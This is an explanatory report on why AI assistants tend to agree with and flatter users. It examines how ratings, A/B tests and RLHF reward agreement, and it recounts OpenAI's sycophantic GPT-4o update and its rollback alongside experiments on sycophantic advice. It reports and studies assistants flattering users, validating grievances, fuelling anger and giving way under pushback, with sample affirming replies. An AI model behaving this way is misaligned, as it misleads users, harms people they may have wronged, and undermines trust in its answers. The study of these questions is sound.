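# User preference for agreeable AI assistants and the market incentive against moral challenge

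## What an agreeable assistant is, and how user approval is measured

Many people now bring questions about their own lives to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking, and users tend to rate agreeable assistants more highly, trust them more and return to them more readily. Companies train their assistants partly on users' ratings and compete for users, so they have a commercial reason to make assistants agreeable, even when users ask whether they did something wrong. People disagree about how strong that reason is and whether anyone should do something about it.

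A user who skipped a friend's wedding over an old quarrel might ask an assistant whether that was fair. An affirming reply might be: "Yes, that was fair. After how things ended between you, you had every right to stay away." A warm reply could still challenge the user: "That quarrel clearly still hurts, and I can see why you dreaded the day. But your friend may have taken your absence as the end of the friendship. Do they know why you weren't there?" A blunt reply would challenge the user without expressing sympathy: "No. You let an old argument outweigh one of the biggest days of your friend's life, and you owe them an apology."

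### Agreement, praise and warmth

Affirmation means telling the user that what they did or plan to do is justified, as the affirming reply does. A moral challenge gives the user reasons to think they may be wrong about what is right, or presents the side of someone they may have wronged. The warm reply and the blunt reply both challenge the user by bringing up the friend. They differ in manner, and a company could change the manner of either without affecting its content.

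Flattery is praise of the user or their ideas, and none of the three replies contains any. The affirming reply would be flattering if it added a line like "It takes real maturity to know your limits." A challenge could also include flattery, as in "You're obviously a thoughtful person, so ask yourself how the day looked to your friend."

Sycophancy, the wider term, covers an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the merits support. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that human flatterers act deliberately to get something for themselves, whereas an assistant's sycophancy comes from training data and design choices. They also distinguish empathy from sycophancy. Empathy involves understanding another person's standpoint and responding to their feelings, and the warm reply does this without conceding anything about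 the wedding.

Researchers do not use the word "sycophancy" consistently. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to behaviours as different as dropping a correct answer under pressure and leaving out criticism that might hurt the user's feelings. So a model's ranking can depend on which behaviour a benchmark measures. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which checks whether models give way when users dispute facts, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which is built around personal advice.

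Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and shifting to match the user's stance on an interpersonal conflict averaged 1.34. Language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The experts disagreed considerably about individual items, but on average they rated flattery and undue agreement as much more sycophantic than a soft manner, which gives some support for treating warmth separately from sycophancy.

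An assistant can also be wrong to disagree. Suppose the quarrel began when the friend spread a lie that led to the user losing a job, and the friend never apologised. Then "yes, that was fair" may be the right answer, and the blunt reply would be confidently wrong. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example of sycophancy in which an assistant hears one side of the story and declares that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. The blunt reply makes the same mistake in the other direction, because it finds the user at fault based on a one-sentence account.

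The definition depends on the phrase "beyond what the merits support", which is hard to apply to moral questions because they seldom have an agreed answer. One proposal, which Ye and colleagues attribute to Atwell and colleagues, is to compare the assistant with an ideal reasoner. The assistant is sycophantic to the extent that it moves further towards the user's stated position than the evidence justifies. A rougher check is to imagine the friend telling the story instead of the user. If the assistant would also assure the friend that they were the one wronged, its agreement is not evidence of who was wronged.

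### How users' reactions reach a company

Companies learn what users think of an assistant mainly through approval ratings, A/B tests and retention.

An approval rating is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, or their choice between two answers to the same question shown side by side. On Claude's website, the thumb buttons appear under every response, and pressing one shares the conversation with Anthropic. Users usually give either kind of rating soon after reading. The user in the wedding case can rate the answer before speaking to the friend, and the friend cannot rate it. Rating is optional, so the results reflect only the users who choose to do it.

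In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the test as one of the last steps before a release. Once a new model looks promising and has gone through safety checks, the company gives it to a small number of users and looks at aggregate data on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns.

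Retention is the share of users who come back within a given time, such as a day or a week. It includes people who never rate an answer, but it is hard to interpret because someone may return either because the advice was good or because it was pleasant to hear. Someone who acts on a warm reply and makes up with a friend may have nothing further to ask, and retention counts them the same as a user who left dissatisfied.

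### From ratings to a trained model

A company can use these reactions to compare two versions of an assistant and release the one that scores better. It can also train on them, which changes the model itself.

An assistant begins as a language model trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, written by people or by other models. The next stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses a large collection of these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones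 less likely.

A reward model of this kind learns only from people's choices. It has no information about what happened between the user and the friend, or about how the advice turned out. If most people who compared answers to questions like the wedding one picked the affirming reply, the reward model will tend to score affirmation highly, including for quarrels that nobody rated.

Ratings are only one part of the training signal, however. OpenAI says it tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that fit the Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), and that users like. The weight given to each affects how the model behaves, as the company found in April 2025, when it had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train on synthetic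 data generated from written principles, though human feedback is still central. They add that most preference datasets record what people want in the short term, which may differ from what serves them in the long term.

In a survey of experts by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% agreed that RLHF or learning from preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. These are opinions, mostly from academics. It is a little odd that fewer experts agreed with the second claim, since users' preference for sycophantic responses is supposed to be the reason this training causes sycophancy.

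### Who pays, and whose reaction counts

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise sales and usage-based APIs as the company's sources of income. Developers use the APIs to build OpenAI's models into their own products, and pay according to how much they use them. Each source of income gives the company a reason to care about a different reaction to its products.

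For subscription services, the user's decision to keep paying ultimately matters most. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, among about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in twelve. A subscriber can tolerate an occasional unwelcome answer if the service is worth the money overall. Free users matter as possible subscribers, and they can leave at no cost.

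Advertising makes return visits more valuable to a company, because advertisers pay to reach people. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it would show ads on the free tier and on Go, which is $8 a month in the United States, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The second promise does not specify how much weight OpenAI gives to return visits. OpenAI also planned to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, so it may earn nothing from the wedding conversation itself, but it earns when the same user returns to ask about hot sauce or a holiday cottage.

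Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized ad revenue at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The company projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August 2026 to more than 100,000 that autumn, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

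Sales to businesses give AI companies a reason to make assistants less agreeable, at least on matters of fact. Employers pay for working code and sound reports, so an assistant that praises a faulty spreadsheet is a liability. It is less clear that these sales encourage moral challenge, since a firm has little reason to care what its assistant tells an employee about a personal matter such as a wedding. Some of the developers who pay by usage may run companion apps, which do well when people keep talking.

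### How many people ask for personal advice

OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of U.S. adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily.

Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for personal matters depend on the question asked. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Among those under 30, one in five did, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Newsday reported much higher figures from a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, in which 27% of Americans, and almost 40% of those under 50, said they take personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. Much of the gap is probably due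 to how the polls define personal use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Elon researchers' report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, lists amusement and roleplay as well as advice on relationships, friendships and life choices.

Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) also reports a narrower figure that is closer to the wedding case. It found that 53% of people who use AI for social and emotional purposes agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. Combined with the 27%, that is about one American adult in seven.

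Surveys count such people even if they ask only rarely, but Anthropic counted conversations. In a sample from March and April 2026, about 6% of conversations on claude.ai sought personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, or about seven in every thousand conversations overall. An assistant could become much more affirming in those seven with little effect on the averages in an A/B test. The figures may also undercount moral questions, because Anthropic looked for people asking what they should do, and the wedding user is asking about something already done.

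Claude was also more sycophantic in conversations about relationships than in most others. An automatic grader found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of them, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Spirituality was higher still, at 38%. People pushed back against Claude more often on relationships than on other topics, and across all guidance conversations the sycophancy rate was 18% where users pushed back and 9% where they did not. A user who answers the warm reply with "you don't know what she did to me" is pushing back, which is when Claude was more likely to give way. Only 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

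### Four views and three questions of fact

Some hold that the market rewards flattery because users prefer agreement, companies measure and train on that preference, and competition pushes every company towards more flattery. Others think the pressure stops at about the level of flattery users already get, because people who enjoy an agreeable assistant dislike a fawning one. A more optimistic view is that enough people want candour for a company to build a business and a good reputation on an assistant that disagrees. Still others think the market will not correct itself and needs outside rules. Critics of that view reply that adults should choose for themselves how much an assistant challenges them.

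These views differ on three factual questions. The first is what people choose when they can compare an agreeable answer with a challenging one. The second is how training uses the ratings they give. The third is whether a reputation for honesty can be profitable when moral advice is a credence good, which is economists' term for a product whose quality buyers cannot judge well even after using it.

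## The view that the market rewards flattery

Myra Cheng, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, began to study sycophancy after noticing how many people were asking AI for relationship advice. Cheng told Fortune (2026) that AI sometimes misled them because it "tends to take your side, no matter what". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred and trusted an assistant that sided with them in a quarrel, even though it left them less willing to make peace. The researchers wrote that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement" and concluded that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it.

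Some former OpenAI employees hold similar views. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, quotes Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company. Krueger said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in an essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hitzig wrote that OpenAI already tries to increase ChatGPT's daily users, probably by making the model "more flattering and sycophantic". *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*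 shows that Hitzig based this remark on press reports, so it is not separate testimony from inside the company.

Miranda Bogen, who used to work on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, puts more weight on competition. She argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that language models all work in much the same way, so customers can easily switch to a better one. Companies therefore try to keep them, for instance by having the assistant remember their past conversations. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, published the essay and wrote in an introduction that companies will keep personalising their assistants, partly to make them more useful and partly to lock users in. An assistant that knows a user well has more material to flatter them with, though neither Bogen nor Toner is writing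 mainly about flattery.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, these remarks make an argument with four steps.

1. Users prefer agreement. They rate an affirming answer above a challenging one and go back to the assistant that gave it. The evidence for this comes under "Do people choose agreement when they can compare?"
2. Companies measure what users prefer, through approval ratings, A/B tests and retention. OpenAI's conduct in 2025, told below, is the best-documented example.
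3. Training and product decisions follow the measurements. The OpenAI case shows how this can happen when a company chooses which version to release, and "Do user ratings make models more flattering?" deals with training.
4. A company that challenges its users loses them to one that does not. "The view that an assistant that disagrees can be sold" and "Can reputation discipline flattery when moral advice is hard to check?" both test this.

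On this view, a company can end up with a flattering assistant even if nobody there wants one. Suppose engineers change an assistant twenty times a year, for reasons unrelated to flattery, and the company keeps only the changes that are followed by more users coming back. Some changes will happen to make the assistant more agreeable. If users like that, the company will keep those changes more often than the others, and the assistant will gradually become more agreeable.

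The argument depends on competition. Without it, a company that noticed the drift towards flattery could accept a slightly less popular product. The Decoder compares assistants with social platforms because a model is less likely to present a challenging viewpoint if doing so might reduce engagement. Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's Bing, has said that people are "ridiculously sensitive" to honest opinions, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. If so, a company could lose users over even a small amount of candour.

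Moral questions are more exposed to this pressure than factual ones. An assistant that approves faulty code will annoy its user as soon as the code fails, and its ratings will drop. If it tells a user they were right to skip a friend's wedding, its ratings don't suffer in the same way, because the friend who was hurt isn't the one rating it.

The modest version of the argument is that user approval gives companies some reason to make assistants more agreeable than they otherwise would, which is hard to deny if users do prefer agreement. The ambitious version is that assistants will become more and more flattering. This also requires that users keep preferring a more agreeable assistant, however agreeable the current one already is.

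### How OpenAI came to release HH

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told The New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said colleagues objected. Until then, the company had judged its work by whether demonstrations impressed people, and some researchers did not see why usage mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

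By then OpenAI was also training on what users preferred, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT was showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asking which they liked better, and engineers used a distillation of those choices to train GPT-4o, the default model from May 2024. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers to the same question. Daily users also rose, by what one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

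The Journal got this from unnamed people who worked on the model. If they are right, OpenAI found in 2024 that a model could become much more popular without becoming noticeably more capable. That fits the argument well, although people may have liked GPT-4o for its speed, layout or warmth as well as for agreeing with them.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of an update to GPT-4o. They were trying to improve its science, its coding, its memory of past conversations and less definite qualities such as intuition. The company picked a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

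HH also had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off, that it was too eager to prolong the conversation, and that it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Managers gave more weight to the measurements, and OpenAI finished rolling out HH on Friday, April 25. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

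OpenAI's own account, published a week later, confirms the outline but leaves out some of these details. The company acknowledged that its A/B tests looked good but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and that it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone. It released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI did not use the name HH or say that daily return had gone up, although its A/B tests do track usage.

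The difference between the two accounts matters because the argument is about commercial motives. In OpenAI's account, the company trusted its users' opinion of a product too much. The employees add that the product brought people back more often, which is worth money. Only their account directly connects flattery with retention, and it rests on what four employees told a newspaper.

### The withdrawal and OpenAI's diagnosis

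Users complained almost at once. ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses, and when someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

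OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In a fuller account, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which it considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It had also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Employees told The New York Times that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

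Training may not explain all of the flattery. Part of it could have come from a few sentences in the system prompt, which are much easier to correct than a model's training. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the system prompts from before and after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that the earlier one included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and try to match their "vibe". According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

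OpenAI had not wanted this behaviour, and its Model Spec already told its models not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The argument predicts this kind of gap between a company's principles and its product. But the gap could also have arisen because nobody at OpenAI was measuring sycophancy when it decided on releases. The company had discussed the risk for some time but had not made a test for it part of the process. Anthropic had had such a test since 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agrees that OpenAI had not run the right tests, and asks what they would have shown if it had.

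After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. If it kept this promise, good A/B results would no longer be enough to justify a launch in the situation that produced HH. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification. The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess, even in principle. If OpenAI judged satisfaction by whether people were still using ChatGPT months later, an assistant that flattered them discreetly might score very well.

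The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly said made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. According to The New York Times, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes the April update as the steepest part of a trend that had been under way for some time. The rollback removed the most conspicuous flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a GPT-4o roughly as agreeable as it had been in early April.

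### GPT-5 and Code Orange

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The harm GPT-4o may have done became clearer over the following months. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August, and by November The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

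Many users disliked the model that replaced GPT-4o, saying that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. One wrote to Altman that the new model might be an upgrade, but had "killed off someone" they had come to think of as a companion. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, so for a time anyone who wanted the more flattering model had to pay for it. This is one of the most direct signs of its commercial value in this history.

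The complaints had other causes too. Newgas, writing on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI bungled the launch and left users with tighter limits and, in effect, less capable models. Users angry about this might well have called the new model cold. Newgas still thinks the basic story is right, and compares OpenAI to a cigarette company that took its product away from addicts and gave in when they protested.

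In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told The New York Times that Turley wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to the report in Low, OpenAI had declared one earlier code orange that year, in the spring, to deal with sycophancy.

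In the same month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be more of a friend again. Users could now choose among personalities that included "friendly" and "quirky", but also "candid" for people who wanted less agreement. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, saw a danger in letting users set ChatGPT's personality. TIME reported that she told readers she might be tempted to make her husband always agree with her if she could edit his traits, and that this would clearly be a bad idea.

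OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The New York Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The company says it aims for "healthy engagement". That is a reasonable goal, but return visits alone cannot show whether the company has achieved it.

In December 2025 Altman raised the alert to "code red". The Journal reported that he told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, in particular through "better use of user signals". His memo gave topping LM Arena as an example of the intended result. User signals of the same kind had made GPT-4o popular and then sycophantic. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback could not have too much influence again, and a spokeswoman said it balances feedback against expert review and testing, so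 that ChatGPT can be warm "without it becoming overly agreeable".

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and devoted users protested again. The company said only about 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Strong attachment to GPT-4o therefore seems to have been rare, though the figure understates how many people would have liked to keep it, since only subscribers could select it.

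Commercial problems led OpenAI to change its priorities in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that ChatGPT had failed to reach a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the rate of cancellations remained a challenge. OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and sales to businesses. According to DT Next's *High-wire act*, Simo told employees that they had to "nail productivity", and OpenAI put its resources into Codex, its coding product, while also building up advertising. Although coding customers have little use for flattery, advertisers want people to come back.

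By August 2026 Simo had left. That month eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* quoted Altman saying that getting safety right matters more "than any company's momentum", but he was talking about a safety scare over AI agents, so the remark is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs approval against candour. People disagree about whether ChatGPT still flatters its users. A reporter for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tried five ways to get flattery from it and ended up less worried than the users who say it is as bad as ever.

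### Does the case support the argument?

The first half of the story can also be read as evidence that the market punishes flattery. OpenAI released a flattering model, its most vocal users objected within two days, and the company backed down. On this reading, the market acted faster than any regulator could have.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist then at Vox, called HH's success in tests and failure in public "a New Coke phenomenon", Fortune reported. In 1985 Coca-Cola introduced a sweeter recipe that had beaten the old one in taste tests, but customers rejected it. People who like a sip of something sweet may not want a whole can. Similarly, users may prefer a flattering answer when they see it next to a plainer one, but tire of flattery when every answer contains it.

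This would explain why HH did well in side-by-side comparisons. It explains less well why people in the test were also more likely to come back to HH daily, since they probably would not have returned if it had already begun to annoy them. Perhaps the test ended before they tired of it. Or perhaps most people never tired of it, and the backlash came from a minority who post about AI and recognise flattery. If people do tire of flattery, a longer A/B test would have caught the problem, and OpenAI would eventually correct it out of self-interest. If most people do not, then OpenAI withdrew HH because of public embarrassment, and a less embarrassing version might have stayed. It is unclear from the published accounts which is right. OpenAI says only that it spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including feedback, before it decided.

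GG remained the default until August, which counts against reading the revolt as a rejection of flattery in general, since users should then have objected to GG too. The complaints that April were mostly about absurd praise, which is easy to notice and funny to share. A user who is told that skipping the wedding was fair has no reason to post a screenshot, because the answer will seem sensible. OpenAI's list of what had gone wrong included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, all of which could do real damage in a quarrel between friends. The company added that it had only recently recognised how much people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

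The claim that a company loses users if it challenges them has the weakest support. OpenAI feared this in October 2025, if the employees' account of Code Orange is accurate. But ChatGPT's rivals were gaining on it for reasons that had little to do with tone. Google's app briefly took first place in the app store after Google released the image generator Nano Banana, and its Gemini 3 model then overtook OpenAI's on LM Arena. Anthropic was winning over companies that wanted help with code. Neither newspaper reports how many people left ChatGPT because GPT-5 was colder, and OpenAI may not know, since it introduced the new model and the new limits together in a bungled launch.

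But the incentive works as long as managers believe that coldness drives users away. Turley apparently believed this, and within weeks of the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI had brought back the older model and was working on warmer personalities. OpenAI could test the belief by giving randomly chosen users a version that is as warm as the current one but challenges them more, then checking after several months whether they were more likely than other users to have left.

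## The view that the market stops at the flattery users already get

Users may want only a certain amount of agreement, whereas the prediction of ever more flattering assistants requires that they always want more. If most people have a favourite level, which economists call a bliss point, companies will raise agreement to that level and stop. On this view, the incentive to flatter is real but has already made assistants about as agreeable as they will get. The revolt of April 2025 fits this, since users rejected HH but had put up with the milder flattery of the version before it.

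The most detailed evidence for this view comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They tested in an experiment whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour, and whether market forces are making assistants more sycophantic. On average, they found no sign of either.

### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

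In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited about 1,500 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The researchers took the set from an earlier project by other economists, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. Some tasks have a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depend on what people want or value, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

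Participants read about a task and clicked a button to show which way they were leaning. In the task with the stranger, the options were sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". Separately for each decision, participants were randomly assigned to go straight to their final choice, to chat first for about three minutes with a baseline assistant, or to chat first with a more sycophantic version. The baseline assistant was GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 with instructions to be friendly and brief. The sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The opening message of each chat told the assistant which way the participant was leaning, unless the participant edited it.

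To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up in the chats. For example, a reason to send the stranger money is that the amount doubles on the way, and a reason not to is that it might get lost. Claude Sonnet 4 then marked which considerations the assistant had raised in each chat. On average, 62% of the baseline assistant's points supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with Claude's markings 79% of the time and with one another's 73% of the time.

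If sycophantic advice makes people more extreme, people who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the two groups' average choices in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's choices in a task vary. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03. After a chat with the baseline assistant, people who had leaned towards the higher option came down by 0.11 and people who had leaned towards the lower one went up by 0.10. The gap narrowed by about 0.22, roughly a fifth. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank, so at least some of the movement was an improvement.

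The more sycophantic version removed most of this effect, narrowing the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Sycophancy therefore does influence people, but even the more sycophantic version did not push their choices further apart than if they had decided alone. It did make the two groups more confident that the right answer lay on their own side, widening the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat.

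Two of the published chats, for example, come from a task in which three strangers each had $3 and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. One participant, who was leaning towards giving little, asked the baseline assistant what it would do. The assistant had already worked out that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the giver, but it answered that it would probably contribute a moderate amount, and the participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after the more sycophantic version called their past experience "a valuable guide" and said it was "perfectly fine" to put their own financial security first.

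Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and most did not predict the main result. 85% correctly expected the baseline assistant to be sycophantic, but 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would drive people apart. Only 10% predicted a narrowing as large as the real one. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that asking about sycophancy first may have led the experts to expect too much of it.

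### What companies supply and what users want

The experiment used two OpenAI models, so Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether other models were more sycophantic. They sent the 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products as of September 2026. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. But about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024.

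This is good evidence that sycophancy has not been climbing, at least in an assistant's first reply. It is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI spent part of this period trying to make its models less sycophantic after an embarrassing failure, so the flat trend may be due to efforts like that rather than to a limit on what users want. The survey could also include only models that were still available in 2026, which leaves out withdrawn versions such as HH. It covers only replies to a single message from a user the assistant has no memory of. In about a quarter of cases the replies contained no relevant points, and the researchers counted those as balanced, which makes models look more alike than they may be.

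The evidence on demand is more directly relevant to the bliss point. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer truthfully. Participants did not know which version they had talked to.

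| | Average | Effect of the more sycophantic version | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

People liked the more sycophantic version slightly less on all three measures. The differences are tiny, and the drop in willingness to use it again just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p is below 0.10 but not 0.05). Using the newer model rather than the older one made about three times as much difference. But this view requires only that people not want more flattery than they already get. The true effect on willingness to use the chatbot again probably lies between a drop of three percentage points and no change, so participants are unlikely to have strongly wanted more agreement.

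They may have been reacting to something other than the agreement, though, because the more sycophantic version also stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. If it had agreed more while remaining just as informative, its ratings might not have dropped. A question like the one about the wedding calls for few facts, so a user would have less reason to find a very agreeable answer unhelpful.

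Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version that agreed less than the baseline, so they cannot show whether users would have liked that better. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used system prompts to create a mildly sycophantic version of GPT-5.4-mini, an extremely sycophantic one, and an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The baseline was the model as supplied. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the four versions. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. The objective version scored lower than the baseline on all three, averaging 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26.

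This supports the idea that a company gains nothing from extra agreement, but it also suggests that a company would lose by supplying less. In a separate test of truthfulness, Naveed and Fain repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The extreme version ended up with the right answer only 9% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline, yet the people who talked to it about policy did not rate it significantly lower. If that is typical, users' ratings would not stop an assistant from becoming more sycophantic for some other reason, such as a side effect of training. However, with only about fifty people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

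Disagreement may also put users off less than it seems to. Naveed and Fain point out that their prompts changed the assistant's tone along with its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone. They might have accepted the same disagreement from a warmer assistant.

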